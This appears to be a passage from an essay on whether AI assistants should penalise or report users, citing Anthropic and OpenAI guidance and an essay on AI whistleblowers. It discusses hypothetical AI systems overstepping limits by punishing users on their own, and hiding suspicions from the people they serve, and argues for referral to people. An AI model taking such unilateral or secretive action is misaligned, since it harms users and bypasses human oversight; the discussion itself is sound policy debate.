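An assistant has some advantages as a judge. It can see the whole exchange, ask a question immediately and respond before the harm is done. Letting it handle a minor problem also protects privacy, because a referral may lead an employee to read an intimate conversation, and many users would rather lose a chat than have a stranger read it. The company can also impose far heavier penalties than the assistant can.

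The case against an assistant penalising a user is stronger when the penalty lasts. Anthropic advises Claude to avoid drastic action on its own because Claude often lacks context that would explain suspicious behaviour, can't always verify claims or consult a colleague, and may be deceived by someone trying to provoke a harmful intervention. A user's enemy could, for example, plant incriminating text in a document that the user then asks Claude to summarise.

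In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI worries that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Letting those models punish users would extend the company's power further.

The assistant can instead refer suspicious cases to people. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes this for AI systems that come across staff misconduct while working inside AI companies. In one of its examples, an assistant notices that someone has removed three safety tests. It checks the records, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. The essay warns that such systems could produce an enormous number of false positives, and recommends acting on their reports as little as possible until their reliability is known.

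The same caution applies to reports about ordinary users. With the error rates and base rate of the main example, 52% of an assistant's referrals would be wrong. A referral should therefore lead someone to look at the case, and the account should stay unchanged until that person has looked at it. The referral should include the user's own explanation and the most plausible innocent reading of the conversation.

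The essay also proposes that the assistant sometimes hide its suspicions from the person it suspects. This may be necessary with an employee who could destroy evidence. A chatbot user usually can't destroy evidence, because the company already has a copy of the conversation. Secrecy would also prevent the assistant from asking a clarifying question that could show the user's innocence.

The assistant should decide only what the user can easily reverse. It can refuse, ask questions, say what will happen next and leave an abusive conversation, but the company should decide anything that affects the user's later conversations. The assistant should also take care when leaving partway through a task. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. If a user becomes insulting while the assistant is moving a company's customer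 records, the assistant should leave the data in a safe state and tell the user where it stopped before it ends the conversation.
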